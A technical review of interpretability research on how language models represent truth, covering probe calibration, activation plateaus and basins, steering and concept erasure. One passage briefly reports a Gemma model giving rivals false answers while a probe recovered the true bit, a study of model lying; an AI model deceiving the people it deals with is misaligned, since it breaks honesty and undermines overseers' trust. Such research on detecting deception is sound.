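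Expected calibration error measures how far the outputs are from this ideal. It groups outputs with similar values, finds the gap between each group's mean output and its share of correct cases, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in the group. For example, suppose one group has 100 outputs with a mean of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and another has 100 outputs with a mean of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

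A probe can be perfectly calibrated even if the model has no degrees of belief. A model might mark every statement as definitely true or definitely false, and be right about 90 per cent of both the true and the false statements. Among 500 true and 500 false statements, it would mark 450 true statements and 50 false ones as true. A calibrated probe that reads these marks without error should therefore output 0.9 for each of those 500 statements, although the model has no intermediate states.

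The calibrated output also depends on the mix of statements. With 100 true statements and 900 false ones, the same model marks 90 true statements and 90 false ones as true, so the calibrated output for statements marked true falls to 0.5, even though the activations have not changed. The probability is how often statements with a given readout are true in that dataset. It matches the model's credence only if the model has credences, the probe reads them accurately, and they agree with the actual frequencies.

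### Two codes with the same calibrated output

Noise can make a strictly two-level code indistinguishable from a graded one. Suppose half the statements are true, and the model marks every statement correctly, with a value of 1 for true and −1 for false. Other features add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a statement with readout z is true is then

φ(z − 1) / [φ(z − 1) + φ(z + 1)] = σ(2z)

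where φ is the standard bell curve. Now suppose instead that the model has a credence for every statement and encodes its log-odds without noise, so that z = ½ ln[credence/(1 − credence)]. If its credences match the actual frequencies, the calibrated output is again σ(2z).

| Readout z | Calibrated output | Two levels plus noise | Graded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | The model marked 60% of these statements true and 40% false | The model has a credence of 0.60 in each |
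| 0.7 | 0.80 | The model marked 80% true and 20% false | The model has a credence of 0.80 in each |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | The model marked 95% true and 5% false | The model has a credence of 0.95 in each |

The credences could also be distributed so that the two histograms are identical. Then each combination of readout and label would occur as often under one code as under the other, and no test that used only one readout and one label per statement could distinguish the two codes.

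Repeated measurements could distinguish a two-level code, with values of −1 and 1, from a graded code that also allows values in between. Suppose a researcher averages the probe's readouts for 16 rewordings of the same statement. If the noise is independent across rewordings, averaging reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. The averages for different statements would then cluster around −1 and 1 under the two-level code, while a statement represented at 0.7 under the graded code would average about 0.7. However, noise that depends on the topic would not average out, so a few intermediate averages would be weak evidence for a graded code.

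### Probes for answer correctness

Other probes predict whether the model's own answer to a question is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on five open models before and after the models answered questions on facts, logic and mathematics, and compared the probes with the models' stated confidence. Before the models answered, the best probes had lower calibration error than stated confidence by 0.18 on facts and 0.20 on logic, but by only 0.01 on mathematics. Their AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.11 before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it.

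The gains in AUROC are better evidence than the calibration results that the activations contain information missing from the models' output. Kale fitted the probes to labelled answers from the same data, whereas the models had no information about how often they would be right when they stated their confidence. A fairer test of calibration would rescale the stated confidence using those labelled answers too. Also, a probe used before the model has answered may be detecting the question's difficulty, which varies by degree, and isn't detecting the truth of any particular proposition.

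In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions, subtracted the average activation for each question's wrong answers from the activation for its right answer, and averaged the differences to get a direction. This direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log probability of the answer. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and questions that invite common errors were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15.

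A probe calibrated on one of these tasks may therefore give meaningless probabilities on another. The small cosines don't prove that the model has separate scales of correctness, because the noise in estimates from 50 examples makes directions look more perpendicular than they are. But Armstrong and colleagues found that the direction from science questions did not transfer to the questions that invite errors, which is harder to reconcile with a single scale.

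### Belief sets and graded stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) used three-class sAwMIL probes to study how beliefs relate to each other in 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is its most probable class, a disbelief if "false" is, and a suspended belief if "neither" is. This rule would produce three sets however the models represented truth, because it ignores how probable the top class is. A statement with a probability of 0.40 for "true" and 0.35 and 0.25 for the other classes counts as a belief, just as one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 does.

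The stability of a belief P is the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which

Pr(P | x) > t

Dies and colleagues estimate Pr(P | x), the probability of P given x, by probing the sentence "Given x, P". They set the threshold t at the lowest "true" probability of any statement in the belief set. A belief's stability is the fraction of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) stays above t, so a belief that stays above it for 440 of 500 statements has a stability of 0.88. The typical average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for nouns.

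A belief's own probability explained less than half the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. But the training labels mark "Given x, P" as "neither" if x is false, and otherwise give it the same truth value as P. A perfect probe would therefore give every true belief a stability of 1 if none of the added statements were false. Lower values may instead reflect how easily an added statement causes probe errors, and Schouten and colleagues had already found that irrelevant text shifts probe outputs.

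A behavioural test provides more independent evidence. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model three times about each. They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer moved in either direction. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

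Dies and colleagues describe the probe's probabilities as estimates of support, not direct observations of a model's credences. Even if stability predicts behaviour, the underlying code might not be graded, since noise in a two-level code could also make some beliefs easier to change.

### Credence as the probability of assent

Credence can also be defined without a probe. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the probability that a model answers "yes" to "Is it the case that p?". This is too low as a measure of credence, because the model might say "indeed" instead or avoid the question. They therefore add up the probabilities of all forms of assent, as(p), and of all forms of dissent, ds(p), and define

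credence(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.55, other forms of assent 0.05, all forms of dissent 0.15, and everything else 0.25. The credence is the probability of assent divided by the total probability of assent and dissent, which is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. This calculation excludes answers such as "I am quite sure that p", so that researchers can separately test whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

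The definition does not require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a standard that a rational model should meet, much like the coherence standard for probes. They also doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to help it match the text, whether or not the text is true. They think fine-tuning for truthfulness could change this.

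The ratio does not distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. If a model assigns a probability of 0.96 to "I don't know", 0.02 to "yes" and 0.02 to "no", its credence is 0.5. A model that assigns 0.5 each to "yes" and "no" gets the same value. The wording of the question may matter too. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models to classify statements as true, false or neither, small changes to the instructions sometimes had a large effect on accuracy.

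A probe's output can differ from the model's probability of assent to the same statement. If the probe gives 0.9 and the probability of assent is 0.7, the cause may be that the researcher calibrated the probe on labelled statements but didn't calibrate the model's answers. A difference in how the two rank statements is more informative, because it means that either the probe is reading something other than what guides the answer, or the answer doesn't express what the model represents as true.

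Hofweber and colleagues restrict their definition to "revealed belief" and say that it fails for models that can lie. Jayabahu's Gemma model gave every rival the wrong secret bit, so defining credence by assent would imply that it believed its false answers. A probe recovered the right bit, but this doesn't establish that the model believed it, since the probe may only have detected what the prompt stated. Evidence that the model used the right bit for another purpose, such as planning its next move, would make it more plausible that the model believed one thing and said another.

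## Small perturbations of the activations

Two codes can give identical probe readouts but affect later layers differently. If the code is near-binary in function, later layers should respond to a value between "false" and "true" much as they respond to one of the two levels. Researchers can test this by changing an activation in small steps while the model runs and measuring how later layers or the output respond.

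### Plateaus and boundaries

In the usual design, the researcher records an early-layer activation from each of two prompts, A and B. The researcher then runs the model on the first prompt again, but replaces its activation with

A + α(B − A)

for values of α from 0 to 1, and measures how far the final activations move. If later layers pass on differences in proportion, the distance rises in a straight line. If they pull intermediate values back towards A or B, the distance stays near zero, jumps somewhere in between and levels off again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus and the jump a boundary.

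In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for plateaus, regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on the output, because the theory of computation in superposition predicts that layers correct small errors. They moved GPT-2 small's activations in straight lines and also rotated them, which keeps their length constant. When they rotated an activation from real text in a random direction, the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. One commenter objected that superposition isn't needed to explain this, since a model that works properly on real text and represents features linearly should give similar results.

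### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They interpolated between two prompts' activations at the last token after the first layer. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The model's top prediction was "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. For pairs like this, as the activation moved from one prompt's to the other's, the output stayed almost constant, changed sharply, and then stayed almost constant again. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly.

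Janiak and colleagues then interpolated between the activations for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books. The typical curve was sharper in larger models. It was nearly straight in models with random weights and grew sharper during training, so the models learn these boundaries. Gates are units in the feedforward blocks that are roughly off when negative and on when positive. By the end of the interpolation, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had changed sign, while the output crossed what looked like a single boundary. A stable region is therefore much larger than the set of activations that share one pattern of gates, and no single gate accounts for its edge.

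Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a region and dissimilar prompts occupy different regions. But the straight line for similar prompts shows that the model passed on the small difference between "mist" and "dust" proportionally, as a graded code would, rather than erasing it.

Plateaus also don't seem to come simply from each feature snapping to its own level. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder directions, with the same strengths as in real activations. The artificial activations had less pronounced plateaus than real ones, even when the angles between the directions were also realistic. Either the plateaus depend on which features occur together, or the autoencoder's directions don't quite match the model's own.

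### How the jump builds up

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus through the layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Freezing the output of the feedforward blocks at its average over the interpolation removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention blocks made little difference. A version of the model without the usual normalisation steps still had plateaus. Some pairs of prompts had no plateaus even in the unmodified model.

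Small changes at each layer can together turn a graded value into a near-binary one. Suppose each layer replaces a value z with 1.5z − 0.5z³, which leaves 1 and −1 unchanged. Over six layers, 0.2 becomes 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995, while −0.2 ends at −0.995. A probe's readings of the same activation can therefore be graded at an early layer and near-binary at a late one.

### Feature directions and their mixtures

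A plateau in every direction could mean only that the model is robust to noise. If the model corrects errors to protect its features, it should suppress perturbations that don't match a feature more than those that do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. (Gemma was the one family in which Janiak and colleagues had not seen similar results.)

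They took the last-token activations of 30 five-token pieces of web text at layer 2 and rotated each towards a chosen direction. They then measured how far this moved the activation at the second-to-last layer and took the median over the 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum distance reached along the less responsive direction.

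They compared pure directions, such as those for gender and wealth, with mixtures of the two. If the two pure directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, a mixture with mixing angle φ breaks it at an angle α that satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The exponent p comes from fitting this curve to the measurements. At p = 2, mixtures break the plateau as easily as pure directions do, after adjusting for any difference between α₁ and α₂. When p is larger, mixtures need a larger push. For an equal mixture of two directions with the same plateau-breaking angle α₁, the equation reduces to

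sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin α₁

The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
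| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The likely features differ from the controls by a small amount. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 40 degrees, an equal mixture with p = 2.42 breaks it at 43. The effect for the model's actual features may be larger. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, so an equal mixture needed a push 12 to 15 per cent larger than a pure direction did. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tilted the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. For matched prompts, p stayed above 2 when they changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts or the way they measured the response.

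They note that plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where real ones lie. Their preliminary attempts to find features by maximising the exponent p also turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

The exponent also provides little evidence about the number of levels. It describes which combinations of two perturbations reach a threshold, not whether the response flattens out again beyond it. A response that grew as the sum of the two components, each raised to the power 2.4, would give p = 2.4 even if it had no second level. The 33 matched-prompt directions include honesty and certainty, but not the truth of a statement.

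### Attracting basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give the most direct evidence of distinct levels along particular directions. They moved activations around a circle centred on the origin and measured speed, which is how fast the output of a later layer changes with the angle. Speed is low on a plateau and peaks at a boundary. They call a region of low speed a basin because they believe the layers draw nearby activations towards it.

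Around a single real activation, speed was low, with peaks at about 90 degrees on either side. A purely linear layer could produce that pattern. It would give

speed² = a + b cos(2θ + c)

where θ is the angle and a, b and c are constants. The minima of this function are always 180 degrees apart. If the layer stretches the activation's own direction more than other directions, one minimum lies at or near the activation.

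The results for pairs of activations are harder to explain this way. Finlayson and colleagues found a separate basin for each of two real activations on a circle through both, with a peak between them, although all the basins lay within one half of the sphere. Pairs of random activations with the same means and covariances as real ones usually shared a basin. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from random pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

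Low speed relative to the surroundings doesn't prove attraction, since outputs may still be spreading apart, just more slowly than at the peak. Finlayson and colleagues have some separate evidence for it. Artificial activations at first grew or shrank in length at unusual rates between layers, but became more like real ones as they passed through the model.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they also found two basins at many token positions along the direction that separates refusal from compliance, with compliant responses in one basin and refusals in the other. When they moved only the first token of a response to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer, and later tokens tended to fall in that basin too.

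English, Chinese and Greek texts also had separate basins. To make Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues shifted each activation to the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. On general web text, the model's top prediction was then Chinese 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed shift. The basin's position therefore helps in choosing how far to move an activation, though the gain is small.

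These are the clearest signs that some features are near-binary in function. But whether to refuse and which language to use are decisions about what to write next, like the decision to abstain in Gemma 4. Finlayson and colleagues did not test a truth direction.

### Step-like outputs from a linear code

A language model's behaviour can change sharply even if every layer responds in proportion to the perturbation, because the model's last step, the softmax, is nonlinear. It turns each token's score, called a logit, into a probability. With two possible answers, the probability of one is the sigmoid of the difference between their logits, and the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1.

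Suppose a model has to answer TRUE or FALSE, and z is the position of the activation along a truth direction. The logit difference might be 2z with a graded code and 4 tanh(2z) with a near-binary code, which levels off at 4 for large positive z and at −4 for large negative z.

| Position z | Graded: logit difference | Graded: probability of TRUE | Near-binary: logit difference | Near-binary: probability of TRUE |
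|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

Both probability curves are S-shaped with flat ends. In the logits, one code gives a straight line and the other levels off.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues observed this effect in a real model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as a narcissist and asked it whether it would say certain things. As they increased the steering strength, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona followed a sigmoid, as it would if the log-odds changed linearly. A model of behaviour that assumed this linear change and also accounted for examples in the prompt predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.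 The pattern held only over a limited range of steering strengths.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives nearly the same curve for any group of tokens, provided that the push changes each logit linearly. If F is the total probability of the group and α is the strength of the push, then

dF/dα = F(1 − F)(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the average change in logit per unit of push for tokens in the group, and μ₂ is the same average for all other tokens. Both averages are weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. If μ₁ − μ₂ were constant, F would be an exact sigmoid.

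The way a study measures changes in predictions can also make the start of the curve look flat. Heimersheim and Mendel used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new predictions, which grows with the square of a small change in logits. With two equally likely answers, a change of 0.1 in the logit difference gives a divergence of about 0.001, and a change of 1 gives 0.12, nearly 100 times as much. Part of the flat stretch up to 40 degrees may therefore come from the measure. The measure can't explain all of it, because random activations showed no plateau on the same measure and later studies found plateaus using distances between activations.

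Reading the response in logits solves this problem but not two others. In models with normalisation, a very large push makes the added vector dominate the activation, so even the logits level off as the push grows. Averaging can also hide steps. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) plots the mean logit difference over a test set at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measures how well steering works by the slope of the best-fitting line. If every example switched abruptly, but at strengths spread evenly over that range, the mean would still rise in a straight line. Looking for levels therefore requires a separate curve for each example.

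### From whole activations to propositions

Suppose a researcher interpolates between the activations at the full stops of "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan." and finds a sharp boundary. The sentences differ in the country they mention as well as in truth value, so the later layers may have switched from one country to the other, with truth value merely changing along with it.

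This kind of test could also miss a two-level representation of truth. The regions in these studies separate activations that lead to different next words, but after a full stop, the likely next words may be much the same whether the statement was true or false. The curve could then be nearly straight, as it was for "mist" and "dust", even if the model uses the two-level representation elsewhere.

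Asking the model whether a proposition is true makes its next word depend on the proposition's truth. But if the prompt allows only TRUE or FALSE, the layers that choose the answer may turn a graded representation into a near-binary output. A jump in the output when the activations are perturbed would then not show that the representation itself is near-binary.

### The experiment that would test a truth direction

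A direct test would start with a truth direction that works across new topics, negated sentences, improbable truths and different contexts. For each statement, the researcher would change only the activation's component along this direction, moving it in perhaps 20 small steps from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Staying within that range avoids most of the distortion from normalisation.

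At each step, the researcher would record truth-probe readouts at several later layers and logit differences for more than one kind of question, including some that call for a graded answer, such as how likely the statement is. If later layers pull values towards two levels, the curve for each statement should become steeper from layer to layer, with most of the change in a narrow part of the range. If they preserve a graded code, the middle fifth of the range should produce about a fifth of the change. Running the same test on a feature known to be graded, such as the size of a number, and one known to be two-valued, such as grammatical number, would show whether the method can tell the two patterns apart.

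A plateau at the start could appear because later layers restore the original value. The rest of the activation and the earlier tokens still carry information indicating that the statement is false, and those layers may use it. The researcher could check for this by running the steps in both directions. If the boundary lies at the same readout whether the statement starts out true or false, the truth direction probably controls it. If the boundary shifts away from whichever value the run starts at, the later layers are probably restoring that value. The researcher should also include statements whose readouts naturally fall in the middle, because an artificial midpoint may be unlike any activation that real text produces.

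No published study appears to have run this test along a validated truth direction, although some come close. Marks and Tegmark moved activations the full distance from the average false statement to the average true one, so their results don't show how the effect changes between those two points. Schouten and colleagues moved premises along a truth direction and used a probe to measure the effect on another sentence. This avoids the forced choice between two answers, but they did not vary the size of the shift gradually.

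In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) state that the share of answers that flip should rise steadily with the size of the push along a truth direction. Both kinds of code predict this. Their main results come from removing the component along a direction instead of varying it. Removing the component along a single direction turned at least 98.6 per cent of truthful answers into untruthful ones in five Qwen and Gemma models. They had trained the directions to flip answers, so the high rate does not show that the directions carry truth specifically.

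## Interventions: does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read a feature accurately from the activations even if later layers don't use it. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. They can erase it, by removing the component of the activations that carries it, or steer it, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs. Both methods have had large effects when applied to truth directions, but something other than truth could cause a large effect.

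### How a readable feature can go unused

Suppose two components of an activation, u and r, both equal 1 after true statements and −1 after false ones. The later layers compute 3u and ignore r. A probe that reads only r classifies every statement correctly. But for a false statement, changing r from −1 to 1 leaves the output at −3, while the same change to u moves it to 3. Because u and r are always equal in unaltered activations, accuracy can't show which one a probe reads.

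Unused components like r can arise in several ways. Some are by-products, such as the logical combinations that even random layers can make readable. Others correlate with the component the model uses. For example, u might be truth and r the probability of the text, or the other way round. Still others carry information that an early layer used, which stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

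A probe may also read a feature that the model used earlier in training but no longer uses. Wang and colleagues compared the predictions of two Pythia models with plain token frequencies at different stages of training. The predictions came closest to those frequencies after 128 steps in the larger model and 256 in the smaller one, then moved away. Probes could still read a token's frequency from the activations long afterwards. This doesn't prove that the models had stopped using frequency, since it may still contribute to better predictions. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training gradient lies along a probe's directions, but warn against citing that measure as evidence that the model uses the feature.

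### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model needs a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. They tested six properties of words in BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it and then projected the activations so that nothing remained along the classifier's directions. For a single direction ŵ of length 1, the projection is

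h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

One round is rarely enough because a new classifier can find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the process until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label. They applied the projection to BERT's last layer and passed the result to the step that predicts the word.

Removing anything from an activation could harm the model, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly.

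| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
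| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases far better than guessing, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at all. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions as a control. For grammatical relations, erasure removed nearly every direction BERT has, and random removal was almost as harmful, so this result is weak evidence about whether BERT uses the relations.

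Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance, as measured by the drop in word prediction. The rank correlation in the table is −0.09, but with only six properties, the true correlation could be almost anything. The figure also depends on how accuracy is measured. The probe for names scored 93.5 per cent, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 86.1. If the probes are ranked by their improvement over that baseline, the correlation is 0.77. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore better evidence than this correlation for the paper's conclusion that high probe accuracy does not guarantee use.

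Even that result depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in this experiment. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7 per cent before any erasure. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the random control, so BERT seems to make some use of that information when it has to infer the word from context.

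Erasing a property from one layer also doesn't keep it out of later ones. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers while the word was visible, and probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. The later layers presumably rebuilt the property from traces that a linear classifier could not detect.

### Erasure in a single step

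Repeated projection can take away hundreds of directions, many of which may have little to do with the property. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the search with a formula. For a label with two values, it subtracts along only one direction, the difference in means δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻:

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

Here μ is the mean of all the activations, and w is δ multiplied by the inverse of their covariance matrix. Ideally, this multiplication turns δ, the difference in means, into the logistic-regression direction. LEACE therefore uses the logistic-regression direction to measure how much to remove, then removes that amount along the difference in means. Afterwards, true and false statements have the same mean activation.

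Marks and Tegmark restate the theorem behind the method. If the two classes have the same mean, a linear probe trained with a convex penalty, such as that of logistic regression, can do no better than give every statement the same output. This is because, within each class, the average penalty is never lower than the penalty for the mean output, and the mean output is the same for both classes along every direction.

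Despite this guarantee, the model may still be able to use information that a probe trained in the standard way would miss. Suppose that half the statements are true and that, after erasure, every false statement has a readout of 0 along some direction, while 90 per cent of true statements have a readout of 0.1 and the other 10 per cent have −0.9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression finds nothing. But a threshold of 0.05 classifies 95 per cent of the statements correctly, and units in a later layer could apply such a threshold.

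### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention can fail by leaving the property in place or by damaging other properties. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the effect of erasure may come from damage to properties that correlate with the target. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, set out to measure both failures. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's measure of memorisation has the same name but is unrelated.)

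They tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", hiding the verb so that BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock". Each intervention targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and was meant to leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. After each intervention, validation probes trained on separate data estimated both properties.

Let p be the probability that the validation probe assigns to "plural". If the intervention is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, its completeness is p. If it is meant to erase the subject's number, the ideal value of p is 0.5 and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. Selectivity is 1 if the probabilities for the other noun stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting.

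| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, as in amnesic probing | Erases the property | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE, another linear method | Erases the property | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Moves the property to the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Moves the property to the opposite value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

AlterRep used the same classifiers that repeated projection uses, but pushed each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. BERT normally chose the correct verb form 98.6 per cent of the time. Under most settings, the intervention made it choose the wrong form almost every time. This is strong evidence that BERT's choice of verb form depends on something these classifiers read.

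The low completeness of erasure is harder to interpret. If the validation probe gave "plural" a probability of 0.9 for every erased activation, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the probe's output no longer depended on the subject. Canby and colleagues suggest that this might happen because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like an erased activation. An activation moved to the opposite value does have a natural counterpart, the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy".

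No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep did best in the last three of the 12 layers, but the nonlinear methods did better in the first nine. Results from the last layer may therefore not apply to truth probes, which usually read the middle of the network.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI. It also reports that HDMI balances completeness and selectivity better than AlterRep, FGSM and a third method on all but one of its sets of test sentences. These tests concern grammar rather than truth. A perfect completeness score means only that the validation probe gave the intended output. The altered activation may not resemble one the model would produce itself.

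### Steering truth judgements

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions affect how a model labels statements. Each prompt contained two Spanish–English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They added a direction to the activations over the end of the third statement, or subtracted it, and recorded D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements steered towards "true", the normalised indirect effect is

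NIE = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_true and D_false are the averages for true and false statements without steering. Suppose D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false ones to 0.37. The effect is then (0.37 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.77. A value of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

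The table gives some of the results for LLaMA-2-13B. All the effects are on translations, whatever statements the direction came from.

| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
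| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The sixfold gap between the two equally accurate city directions depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-70B, logistic regression and difference in means had similar effects from false to true (0.55 and 0.58), and logistic regression had the larger effect from true to false (0.99 versus 0.89).

Accuracy and effect also diverged for the number comparisons. Adding "smaller than" sentences improved accuracy on translations but cut the effect on them from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

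The direction for probable text, in the last row, was trained without truth labels, yet its effect was 0.70, nearly as large as that of the direction from cities. Probes for probable text are also accurate on translations, where truth and text probability are closely correlated. A large effect on affirmative translations therefore doesn't show whether a direction represents truth or text probability. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the two are negatively correlated, would separate them better.

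### Why equally accurate probes steer differently

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Truth, t, is 1 or −1 and lies along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature, g, varies along (0.8, 0.6):

h = t(1, 0) + g(0.8, 0.6)

If g varies widely, logistic regression learns w = (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to g's direction, so the readout is 0.6t whatever the value of g. The difference in means is δ = (2, 0), since g has the same average for true and false statements.

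Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false activation changed that probe's readout to its value for the average true activation. For difference in means, the added vector is δ. For logistic regression, it is (w·δ)w, or (0.72, −0.96), which points in a different direction from δ and is shorter, with a length of 1.2 instead of 2. The published comparison therefore mixes the effect of the vector's direction with the effect of its length.

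If later layers read the first component of the activation, the difference-in-means shift changes what they read by 2, and the logistic-regression shift changes it by 0.72, which is 36 per cent as much. In general, when later layers read along δ, the logistic-regression shift has cos²φ times the effect of the difference-in-means shift, where φ is the angle between w and δ. The effects of 0.13 and 0.77 would correspond to an angle of about 66 degrees if the model's response were linear. If later layers read along w instead, the two shifts would have the same effect.

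Difference in means has an advantage here because adding δ turns the average false activation into the average true one. Any later linear computation will therefore respond, on average, as it does to the real difference between false and true statements, whichever component it relies on. In the earlier example, δ would include both u and r, so steering along it would work even though r does nothing.

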